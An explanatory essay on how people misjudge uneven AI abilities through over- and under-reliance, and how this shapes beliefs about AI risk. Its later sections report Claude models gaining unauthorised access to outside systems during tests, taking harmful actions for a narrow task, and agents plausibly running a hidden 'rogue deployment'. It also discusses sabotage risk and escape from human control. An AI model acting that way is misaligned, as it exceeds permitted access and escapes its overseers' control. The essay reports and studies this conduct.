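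Longoni and colleagues argue that people are probably wrong to assume government AI systems are similar, since agencies buy them from various contractors or build their own. The assumption is often correct for chatbots. Leading models miscounted the letters in "strawberry" for the same reason, and several products may run on a single model. Someone who saw a chatbot make that mistake in 2024 could reasonably expect the same of another chatbot from that year, but not of later models that had learned to spell the word out first.

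### From one blunder to "AI is weak"

The common account of how people come to dismiss AI has four steps:

1. People see an AI system make a mistake.
2. They hold it against the system more than they would hold the same mistake against a person.
3. They expect the system to fail at other tasks, and other AI systems to fail too.
4. They conclude that AI in general is weak.

For chatbots, only the first step is certain. The evidence for the extra penalty comes mainly from statistical forecasts, and the comparison by Herold and colleagues found little sign of it for AI. The parenting chatbot study showed that strange mistakes reduced trust more than ordinary ones, but the chatbot made both kinds, so the study did not compare a machine with a person.

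In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, part of people's opinion of an AI assistant carried over from one task to the next, but most of it did not. The best evidence that opinions spread between systems concerns the government algorithms. Longoni and colleagues think transference probably extends to virtual assistants and customer service chatbots, but they did not test this.

The final step has the least support. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, failures on easy tasks lowered people's expectations of AI only slightly more than failures on hard tasks did, and people still bid for the tool after seeing it fail five times.

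None of these experiments follows the same people through all four steps. If the effect weakens at each step, a single mistake will do little to change someone's view of AI as a whole. People would then dismiss AI only after repeated failures, or if they already doubted it and took the mistake as confirmation.

### Why a strange mistake can justify caution

Penalizing a machine more than a person for the same mistake can be rational. This is because people know a good deal about how other people fail, while a strange error by an AI may be the first sign of a fault of unknown extent.

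Suppose that a sound worker, human or AI, fails 1% of easy tasks, and one with a hidden fault fails 20% of them. An employer thinks there is a 1% chance that a new member of staff has such a fault and a 10% chance that a new AI system does. Each then fails an easy task. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the AI has the fault rises to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.01} = 0.69$$

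For the person, the same calculation gives 0.17.

| | Expected failure rate before the mistake | Expected failure rate after it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| AI system | 2.9% | 14.1% |

The employer has applied the same rule to both mistakes, yet the AI has lost far more trust. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, a worker must be right at least 90% of the time to be worth using. After the mistakes, the employer's estimate of accuracy is still high enough for the person but has fallen below 90% for the AI.

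This defence depends on the employer's initial guess that hidden faults are more common in AI, so it weakens as evidence accumulates. A long record of good work on similar tasks would outweigh one strange failure. The defence also does little to justify rejecting the model for participants in the forecasting studies who had watched both the model and the human attempt the same kind of forecast 10 or 15 times. The next forecasts came from the same pool, so an undiscovered fault was unlikely, and most of these participants had seen the model do better.

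The defence also doesn't support the conclusion that AI is weak, because the hidden fault in the example affects easy tasks and is not evidence about hard ones. An employer could reasonably stop trusting the system with invoices and still expect it to solve a research problem that nobody on the staff could.

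## Algorithm appreciation and overreliance: trusting a system too far

People often give advice more weight when they think it comes from a machine. Psychologists call this algorithm appreciation. It differs from automation bias, which means following an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, and from overreliance, which means accepting AI output that is wrong.

Suppose a satnav picks the better route 95% of the time and a driver alone picks it 80% of the time. A driver who gives the satnav's route more weight than a passenger's identical suggestion shows algorithm appreciation. If the driver stops reading road signs, that is automation bias, and if the driver turns into a closed road because the screen shows it as open, that is overreliance. But a driver who cannot tell good suggestions from bad ones still does better to follow them all, with 5 poor routes in 100 instead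 of 20. Heavy trust is a mistake only if the driver could have spotted the closed road, or if the satnav is worse than the driver on that kind of trip.

### The same advice with two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people move towards advice. In their first experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The measure is called weight on advice:

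$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{first guess} - \text{final guess}}{\text{first guess} - \text{advice}}$$

Weight on advice is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average of 415 earlier guesses and one pound below the man's true weight. A participant who first guessed 183 pounds and then 174 would have a weight on advice of (183 − 174) / (183 − 163) = 0.45.

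That was the average among people told that the advice came from an algorithm. Among those told it came from other people, the average was 0.30, which would have moved the same participant only to 177. The extra trust therefore reduced the error from 13 pounds to 10.

Participants also gave more weight to the algorithm than to other people when predicting songs' chart positions (0.37 versus 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 versus 0.26). When 119 researchers in the field predicted the result of the attraction experiment, on average they expected participants to give the algorithm less weight.

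Participants who preferred the algorithm could still trust it too little. In a further experiment, the algorithm's advice drew on the guesses of 314 people, so participants would have done best to adopt it completely, a weight of 1. They gave it a weight of 0.34. They also gave advice from one randomly chosen person a weight of 0.24 when about 0.5 would have been best, so they underweighted the algorithm's advice by more.

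Experts gave advice even less weight. Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public on the photograph and three forecasts, such as whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016. The public gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals heavily discounted both. The professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's when both groups received algorithmic advice.

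The accuracy result is based on only three events, and the advice was badly wrong about one of them. It put the chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016 at 12%, and one did. Under the study's scoring rule, where lower is better, the three pieces of advice averaged 0.68, worse than the 0.50 earned by answering "50%" every time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that experts in general should defer to algorithms more, though it does show convincingly that these professionals resisted advice.

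These results are compatible with algorithm aversion, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues also reused the airline forecasting task without showing anyone a track record. 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, while 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be people's confidence in their own judgment.

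### How a peak leads to trust in a trough

Someone who assumes that tasks easier for people are also easier for AI may stop checking the AI's easier work after an impressive result, and so miss errors that would reveal a weakness. Even a modest misjudgment can have this effect. In the earlier invented example, an observer who had seen one hard success expected the AI to pass 90% of easy tasks, but the correct figure was 78%. Suppose that checking a task takes one minute and reliably finds any error, and that an uncaught error wastes eight minutes. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above one in eight, or 12.5%. The observer expects errors in only 10% of tasks, so they stop checking. The true rate is 22%, so skipping a check saves one minute but wastes an average of 1.76 minutes.

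### The consultants and GPT-4

The best-known experiment on this problem introduced the term "jagged frontier". Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) first released the results of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* in September 2023. They studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants at their level. Some worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on how to write good prompts. Their performance in the experiment could affect their bonuses.

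About half the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market. This involved 18 tasks, including brainstorming ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had tested the tasks beforehand to confirm that GPT-4 could do them well.

The other consultants had to advise a company's chief executive which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers revised this case until GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given the instructions and materials.

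| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: quality, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe project: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: right answer | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe project, GPT-4 improved the work of both stronger and weaker consultants, with larger gains for the weaker ones. On the brand case, it made consultants faster but less accurate. Among those who would have solved the case alone, the accuracy rates imply that at least one in six got it wrong with GPT-4, and more than one in four with GPT-4 and training. The shares could be higher, because GPT-4 may also have helped some consultants who would otherwise have failed. The training clearly did not prevent the error, though the gap between the two AI groups could be due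 to chance.

Graders who did not know the right answer scored the recommendations on how coherent and persuasive they were. They gave consultants who had used AI higher scores even when the recommendation was wrong, so a manager reading one of these reports would have had little warning of the error.

Each consultant worked on only one of the two projects, so the experiment does not show that GPT-4's strengths led them to trust it on the brand case. They may have formed their opinion of GPT-4 before the experiment, or welcomed a quick answer. The researchers also used a single case, which they chose because it would mislead GPT-4, so the fall in accuracy does not measure how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work.

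Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that any task may come within AI's abilities when a new model is released. Field studies since 2023 have had mixed results. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite research on small businesses in Kenya, where stronger entrepreneurs benefited from AI advice and weaker ones tended to do worse. In a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues, AI tools slowed professional software developers by 19%, contrary to expectations. But these studies measured business results and working time, not how often people accepted wrong answers, and coding tools have improved greatly since early 2025. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a July 2026 review, finds early evidence both for and against the idea that working with AI erodes people's own abilities.

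*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a more recent experiment in which participants saw a model's top two answers. This help raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on 46 questions that the model had answered correctly. On 76 that it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and could have been due to chance. The paper interprets the difference as overreliance, but the effect was much milder than what happened to the consultants, since the help did not make people less accurate even when the model was wrong.

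### Why wrong answers look right

People who don't know something often reveal it by hesitating or contradicting themselves. A language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right. Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to see a mind behind coherent text, much as people see faces in clouds. Someone who takes fluency as a sign of understanding has no reason to become suspicious when the conversation moves to a subject the model handles badly.

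The probability a model assigns to its answer being right, which users do not normally see, can be a better warning of error than the answer's wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared this probability with users' confidence in the same answers. Across the main experiments, 301 people judged answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Each person read 40 questions with the model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

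The models' internal confidence contained useful information about their reliability that their ordinary explanations mostly failed to convey. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The confidence of people who read the explanations was higher for the right answer only 59 to 60% of the time.

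Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers had the models produce long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words), short ones (24 to 34 words) and bare answers of about nine words. People were more confident after a short explanation than after a bare answer, and most confident after a long one. They told right answers from wrong ones 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with bare answers, a difference that could easily be noise.

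Participants also overestimated the models' overall accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM 2 only 50%. Someone who knew how well these models usually performed could still have overestimated their accuracy on this set. The selection of questions would not explain why participants were so poor at telling which answers were wrong.

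People did give lower estimates of accuracy for answers that opened with "I am not sure" than for those that opened with "I am sure". When the researchers selected responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to its actual accuracy. Their own answers did not improve, however, probably because most of them knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

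### How often models guess

A model can also reduce the risk of overreliance by declining to answer instead of guessing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Among the questions a model does not answer correctly, the "hallucination rate" is the share where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

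A rate of 59% means that the model gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the other 20. That is about 12 wrong answers, or 13% of all the answers it gives. A second model answers only 20 correctly and gives wrong answers to 4% of the other 80. That is about 3 wrong answers, or 14% of its answers. The two models' answers are therefore about equally reliable. The second model makes fewer errors, but it leaves 77 questions unanswered.

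The figures still show that leading models differ greatly in how they handle questions they cannot answer. Someone used to a model that usually declines such questions may assume that any answer reflects knowledge, and make the same assumption about a model that usually guesses.

### Using AI when it saves no time

People can also overestimate how much AI helps with tasks it does well. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, May 2026) reported three studies of 2,691 people doing simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist. People expected a chatbot to save them an average of 55.7 seconds per task. The actual saving was 7.5 seconds, too small to distinguish from chance. On the easier tasks, people took 70 seconds with AI and 60 without it, largely because they had to write a prompt and read the response.

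Participants also used AI more than expected. One group predicted that they would use it for 33% of tasks, while another group, free to choose, used it for 47%. On the easier tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. In the third study, people who had first been assigned to use AI chose it for 44.5% of later easy tasks, while those who had first worked alone chose it for 27.7%. Those who had started with AI were also more likely to think it was faster.

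This is overuse of AI, which differs from overreliance because a chatbot that adds two numbers slowly may still add them correctly. The overuse was not always irrational, since someone might reasonably accept a slower method that takes less thought. When Yu and colleagues assigned people to work with or without AI, those with AI reported less mental effort, although the reduction was again smaller than people expected.

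### When people prefer AI and when they prefer humans

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review in *Psychological Bulletin* of 442 results from 163 studies, suggests that aversion and appreciation depend on what people think a task requires. According to its co-author Jackson Lu in MIT's *How we really judge AI*, people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. When both conditions held, people preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations; otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations.

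Sales forecasting can meet both conditions, whereas counselling would usually fail the second. The matchmaking task in *Algorithm appreciation* is a harder case, because its subject is very personal and people still gave the algorithm more weight. Perhaps participants saw the task as a prediction about strangers that required no personal treatment.

MIT Sloan explains that a group of coders rated how capable AI would seem in each study and how much the task called for a personal approach. These ratings may differ from what the participants thought. The framework also predicts only what people prefer, not whether they are right. Someone impressed by AI's work on one task may think it more capable than a human at another task where it is worse, and would then prefer AI where using it does harm.

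Measured aversion to AI also depends on how researchers study it. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not All AI Is Created Equal*, reviewed two decades of experiments on consumers. Across 76,142 participants, the average preference against AI was 0.21 standard deviations, but aversion was weaker in more realistic studies, and Zehnle and colleagues argue that it is often a product of the research methods.

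People's stated preferences can differ from what they do. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants preferred models whose input data had been chosen by both an algorithm and experts, followed by experts alone and then an algorithm alone. Yet other participants, whom the researchers assigned to one of the three kinds of model, relied on the advice equally in each case. In the simple-task studies, people used AI more than the predictions suggested. By contrast, *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism* (Peng, Sun and Feng, 2026) combined 46 experiments and found that people who judged AI neutrally still tended not to choose it. A survey of attitudes alone could therefore overstate or understate how much people will rely on AI.

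### Can one person make both errors?

The same person could trust an AI system too much on one task and too little on another. Dreyfuss and Raux's ChatGPT study found this pattern in people's average expectations for easy and hard problems, but did not measure whether people would accept ChatGPT's answers.

The multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues did record what people accepted. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they overruled it, the model had been right in 39% of cases. Together with the models' overall accuracy, these figures imply roughly the following for every 100 answers:

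| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant chose the model's answer | 42 | 40 |
| Participant chose another answer | 7 | 11 |

Overreliance was therefore nearly six times as common as underreliance. Much of it was hard to avoid, since most participants had no specialist knowledge and did slightly worse than the model when they overruled it. These totals cover the whole group, so they may combine people who accepted nearly everything with people who were suspicious throughout.

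The carry-over between tasks that Biswas and colleagues found suggests how one person could both underestimate and overestimate the same system. Their simulated assistant was worst at grammar, better at planning trips and best with pictures. Someone who started with grammar could therefore expect too little of it with pictures, and then too much when planning trips.

A direct test would have to give the same people tasks a system does well and tasks it does badly, then count how often each person wrongly accepted the system's answers and how often they wrongly rejected them. The consultant experiment had both kinds of task, but no consultant worked on both.

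## From beliefs about ability to beliefs about danger

Greater ability makes an AI system more dangerous in some ways and less dangerous in others. Some harm comes from a system's power, as when a criminal uses it to break into a bank's network or the system itself pursues a goal that hurts people, and this becomes more likely as ability grows. Other harm comes from mistakes, such as deleting the wrong records or recommending the wrong dose, which are less likely when the system is better at the task. The same wrong belief about ability can therefore make one danger look too small and another too large.

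| | Harm through the system's power | Harm through its mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ability underestimated | Danger looks too small: nobody prepares for attacks the system could carry out | Danger looks too large: people keep the system off work it would do safely |
| Ability overestimated | Danger looks too large: people guard against attacks it could not carry out | Danger looks too small: people stop checking work that contains errors |

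People who dismiss AI as hype tend to overlook the harm that capable AI can cause, while people who trust it too much tend to overlook the harm from its mistakes. For example, a sceptic who checks every figure a chatbot produces is well protected against its errors, but may be unprepared when someone uses a similar model to break into their company's servers.

Developers' own risk assessments include harm from mistakes as well as from dangerous goals. In February 2026 Anthropic considered what might happen if powerful organisations relied heavily on its models, for example to write critical code. A model might do damage by pursuing dangerous goals, either persistently or only in some situations, or by making "more innocent mistakes" where the stakes were high.

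Danger also depends on which abilities a system combines. Morris and colleagues imagine one model that is very persuasive but often wrong about facts, and another that is skilled at cyberattacks but easy to talk out of its safeguards. The two would need quite different precautions even if they had the same average score.

A more reliable system can cause more total harm through its mistakes, because people give it more work. A system that fails at 5% of 1,000 tasks makes 50 mistakes. If its successor fails at only 0.5% but people give it 20,000 tasks, it makes 100.

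### "It fails at simple things, so it cannot be dangerous"

Written out in full, this argument has three premises:

1. The system fails at tasks that most people find simple.
2. A system that fails at simple tasks will also fail at hard ones.
3. Serious harm requires success at hard tasks.

Together, these premises imply that the system cannot cause serious harm. People usually state only the first, which is often true. The third overlooks harm caused by mistakes, since recommending the wrong dose takes no skill. But the argument mainly depends on the second, in which people again project human patterns of ability onto AI. GPT-6 Astra is a counterexample because it solves research-level mathematics but misreads an empty result.

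A more careful sceptic could drop that premise and argue that a catastrophe takes many steps, that the system is bad at one of them, and that one failed step is enough to prevent the catastrophe. Morris and colleagues lend this some support by pointing out that planning a biological attack or carrying out a cyber intrusion usually requires a combination of reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge.

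This version also depends on an unstated premise, that nobody can get around the weak step. That premise holds when the step is essential, the system has to do it alone, and it gets only one try. A robot that cannot open doors will not rob a locked house by itself, but it might if a burglar opened the door.

### A chain with one weak step

Suppose a harmful project has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a system succeeds at each 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole project succeeds with probability

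$$0.95^{10} = 0.60$$

Now suppose the system succeeds at one of the steps only 20% of the time. The probability drops to

$$0.95^{9} \times 0.20 = 0.13$$

So far the sceptic is right, as one weakness has removed most of the danger. But if attempts are cheap, the system or the person using it can try again. With twenty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-0.126)^{20} = 0.93$$

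A person could also do the weak step. If that person succeeds 95% of the time, a single attempt is back to 60%.

The 93% depends on two assumptions, the first of which is that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that the system can always do the difficult step against one target in five and never against the other four. Its success rate on that step across targets would still be 20%, but twenty attempts on one target would succeed only about 20% of the time, because the same obstacle would stop every attempt on the other four.

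The other assumption is that a failure does not end the effort. But a failed intrusion may alert the victim, and a failed fraud may lead a bank to close the account.

| Situation | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One attempt, every step at 95% | 60% |
| One attempt, one step at 20% | 13% |
| Up to 20 independent attempts | 93% |
| Up to 20, and each failure has a 1 in 10 chance of ending the effort | 59% |
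| Up to 20, and each failure has a 1 in 2 chance of ending it | 22% |
| First failure ends the effort | 13% |
| 20 attempts on one target, and the weak step is impossible against four targets in five | 20% |
| One attempt, a person does the weak step at 95% | 60% |

The numbers are invented, and real steps are seldom independent. But the example shows that to be reassured by an AI's weakness at one step, someone would need to know whether the harm requires that step, whether anyone can repeat or replace it, and how likely a failure is to reveal the attempt.

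Coey uses the same arithmetic to study economic benefits. In the O-ring model, output is the product of performance on every task, so one bad task spoils the whole. The model is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If the work is easy to divide, an organisation can give each task to the AI or the person, whichever does it better, so AI can be very useful long before it is good at everything.

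The reasoning applies equally to a criminal organisation. Coey adds that some jobs are messy and hard to divide, so a single assignment mixes tasks AI does well with tasks it does badly. AI's weaknesses probably give the most protection against harmful projects of that sort. But people can reorganise work to suit the system, and Coey expects them to build new sequences of tasks in which AI succeeds at every step.

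### When peaks matter and when the floor does

A system's best performance matters most when one success is enough. Coey's example is scientific work that is easy to check, where one correct proof or one new drug with the right properties solves the problem, however many attempts failed before it. An attacker searching for one way into a network is in a similar position, as long as the failed attempts go unnoticed.

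An AI's worst performance matters most when a single failure can be catastrophic. Coey's example is a chatbot with a huge number of users, where one case of AI-induced psychosis can have terrible consequences. Some activities depend on both the AI's best and worst performance. A self-driving car becomes safer if it senses more than a human driver could, and also if it stops making mistakes that no human driver would make.

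An average score is a poor guide in either case. Suppose an AI agent handles 100 kinds of request equally often. It never fails at 99 of them but makes a serious mistake in 20% of requests of the remaining kind. Its overall success rate is 99.8%, but over 1,000 requests it would make two serious mistakes on average, and the chance of at least one is 86%. If its owner knew which kind of request caused the mistakes and gave those requests to a person, the agent would make none.

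### "It is superhuman at hard things, so it can be left to act"

The argument for handing over control starts from success:

1. The system outperforms experts at hard tasks.
2. The tasks in this job are easier than those.
3. A system that does hard tasks well does easier ones at least as well.
4. A system that can do every task in a job can safely do the job alone.

The conclusion is that people can let the system act on its own. The third premise is unstated, and it is another case of people projecting human traits onto AI. They assume that a system that can do hard tasks can also do easy ones, as a person usually could.

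In a June 2026 evaluation, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before. Yet it occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions, and in a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. A manager who had seen only the solved tasks might not have thought to check whether the model had understood the assignment.

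The fourth premise can fail even when the system has all the skills it needs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The models were running without the cyber safeguards that released versions have, which is standard in such tests.

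Human error explains only part of these incidents. People caused the misconfiguration, and Claude would arguably have harmed nobody if the information it received had been correct. But in a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents known at the time to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions "in pursuit of a narrow task".

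The incidents were rare, which makes this kind of failure hard to find by testing. Anthropic's initial search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the four incidents, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would contain no incidents 98% of the time. The rate is only a rough guide, because it may be higher among runs that had internet access, and the search missed some of those. Still, a system can pass a long test without a serious failure and then fail several times in heavy use.

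The argument for leaving an AI system unsupervised is sometimes sound. A chess engine can choose its own moves because it is superhuman at every part of the game and a bad move hurts nobody. A system that writes mathematical proofs can work alone if a proof checker rejects the wrong ones. In each case, either the job stays within what the system does well or errors are easy to catch before they do damage. An agent with access to a company's payment system meets neither condition unless someone has tested it on that work and can reverse its payments.

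### Does unevenness make AI safer?

Morris and colleagues give reasons on both sides. A system that is brilliant at coding or science but has little awareness of context might pursue a narrow objective without foreseeing the consequences. They call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay giant of Jewish folklore. Coey makes a similar point about misuse, arguing that a system is dangerous if it is good at explaining biological weapons but bad at judging a user's intentions. The hacking incidents also fit the pattern, because a less skilled model could not have got into the systems and one that better understood its situation might have stopped.

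On the other hand, a very uneven system may be unable to carry out a complex plan alone. It would need people to fill the gaps, which would give them chances to notice what it was doing. Morris and colleagues think such a system arguably poses less risk of escaping human control than one with more even abilities. They therefore treat improvement in a system's weakest abilities as a warning sign. In the ten-step example, improving the weak step from 20% to 95% raises the average success rate per step only from 87.5% to 95%, but makes the whole project nearly five times as likely to succeed without help.

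These arguments are compatible because they concern different dangers. Weak spots that keep a system dependent on people protect against the system acting alone. They protect much less against people who want to do harm, because those people can do the steps the system does badly. They also make accidents more likely if the person in charge doesn't know about them. The jaggedness index cannot distinguish these cases because it doesn't account for which tasks the system does well. Morris and colleagues say that researchers still need to study how measures of unevenness relate to real risks.

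Coey mainly criticizes people who judge AI by its worst performance. If a system is very uneven, its best abilities will be far beyond human level by the time its worst ones reach that level. Coey therefore calls worst-case performance a "lagging indicator" and says that relying on it, which usually seems cautious, is "closer to the opposite of caution". In the ten-step example, someone who waited for the weak step to improve would react too late, because the project could already succeed 60% of the time with a person's help.

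This criticism is strongest for harms that require only a few of a system's strongest abilities, or where people can make up for its weakest ones. The weakest abilities are relevant to what a system could do if it had to act entirely alone. They also matter to someone deciding whether to let an agent manage a hospital's prescriptions. But weakness in some abilities is not evidence against every kind of danger.

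If unevenness is temporary, so is the protection it provides. Toner gives several reasons to expect it to last, including two that concern danger directly. AI does better when everyone is cooperating than when an opponent is trying to trick it. Scientists using AI in their own laboratory have no reason to sabotage it, but hackers can hide instructions in a web page that an agent reads, and a military system faces enemies with good reason to mislead it. AI is also worse at physical work than at work on a computer. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for experiments and has to figure out why they do not quite work. Such hands-on experience is hard to get from text.

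Lasting weaknesses of this kind could slow some dangerous projects, particularly those that need skilled laboratory work. But Toner warns that AI could remain uneven and still be very disruptive in the short run. The order in which abilities arrive could also matter a great deal. If AI becomes good at finding software flaws before it is good at fixing them, attackers will have an advantage for a while. Toner therefore argues for developing defensive uses now, such as protection against cyberattacks and pandemics, in case they do not improve on their own.

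Uneven abilities could also speed up AI development. Morris and colleagues note that engineering work slows much machine-learning research, so a model that is excellent at coding could accelerate that research even if the model had few good research ideas. In May, METR (2026) raised a related objection to Anthropic's February risk report. The report's argument focused on models automating research, and METR thought it left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

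### How a "low" rating ages

Limited ability can be a good reason to think a system is safe for now. In August 2026 Anthropic gave a "low" rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning a tendency to act against their developers' intentions. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the rating was "very low" in February and that the company attributed the increase to the recent cybersecurity incidents. The first claim in the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.

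In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

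The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication process.

The reasoning is more careful than "it fails at simple things, so it cannot be dangerous", because it concerns abilities that the harm would require. But it shares one weakness with that argument, which is that it stops working when the system improves. A simple model shows how fast this can happen. The chance that an AI system causes a particular catastrophe on its own is

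$$P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{tries} \mid \text{able}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail} \mid \text{able and tries})$$

Suppose these are 1%, 10% and 50%. The risk is then 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to do it and nothing else changes, the risk is 2.5%, or one in 40. The training and safeguards are no worse than before, but lack of ability no longer keeps the risk as low. To bring the risk back to one in 2,000, developers would have to make the product of the other two factors fifty times smaller. Even that would not be enough if the more able model is also better at getting past safeguards, which it may be.

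Evidence that a model lacks an ability can also become outdated. A test reveals a system's limits only if the system fails some of it. METR could not use its 38 tasks to set an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do, and would have needed more hard tasks. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a similar problem with automated research, where Anthropic kept its rating at "low" but with less conviction, because its best tests had become too easy for the models. In the report's misalignment section, Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale", so a model may not show the near-successes that would serve as a warning.

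Experience from real use is another source of reassurance, but it too applies to a particular model. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A new model has no such record when its developer first uses it internally.

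Anthropic's ratings of the sabotage risk from its models have risen. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from that summer's models as very low but not fully negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) based its own verdict partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. By April 2026 Anthropic called the risk very low but higher than before, and by August it called the risk "low". These labels have no numbers attached, so they cannot show how much the risk grew.

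Although AI agents have limited abilities, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people knowing about it.

In November, METR again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. METR had much more access to non-public information this time and found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which neither review covered. Whether its risk is also low depends on what it can do that the July models could not.

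## How the public judges AI ability and risk

Most Americans rate AI's present abilities fairly high, and most are worried about it. The American public as a whole is therefore a rather poor fit for the common account in which ordinary users run into AI's weak spots, conclude that it is overhyped, and so underrate its dangers. That account probably does describe some people.

The forum essay *Bimodal AI Beliefs*, which offers no data, describes a new user who has heard big claims about ChatGPT, catches it getting a detail wrong, and from then on thinks of it as a toy. It argues that people who use AI for work forgive the same mistake because they get so much else out of it, so the two groups' opinions diverge.

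### Karpathy's two groups

Andrej Karpathy made the best-known version of the argument in a post on X in April 2026. He wrote that one group tried a free version of ChatGPT sometime in the previous year and still judges AI by it. They laugh at invented facts and at videos of OpenAI's voice product getting the car wash question wrong. A second group pays for the newest coding agents and uses them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. They have watched a model work through problems that would normally take days or weeks, and they take AI's abilities, including hacking, much more seriously.

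Only part of this argument is about unevenness, since the two groups also use different products. But Karpathy adds that even someone who pays $200 a month may notice little improvement in searches, writing or advice, because the largest gains have been in technical work.

Axios' *The three realities of AI* divides people into power users, doubters and resisters. Doubters see AI as glitchy chatbots and viral failures, which fits the claim that uneven abilities distort judgments of risk. Resisters are harder to explain this way, because they believe AI is powerful and oppose it for that reason. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* suggests that for many people AI is "simultaneously underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". If so, people can be unimpressed by a chatbot and still fear AI. Both articles rely mostly on anecdotes, so surveys are a better test.

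### What people think AI can do now

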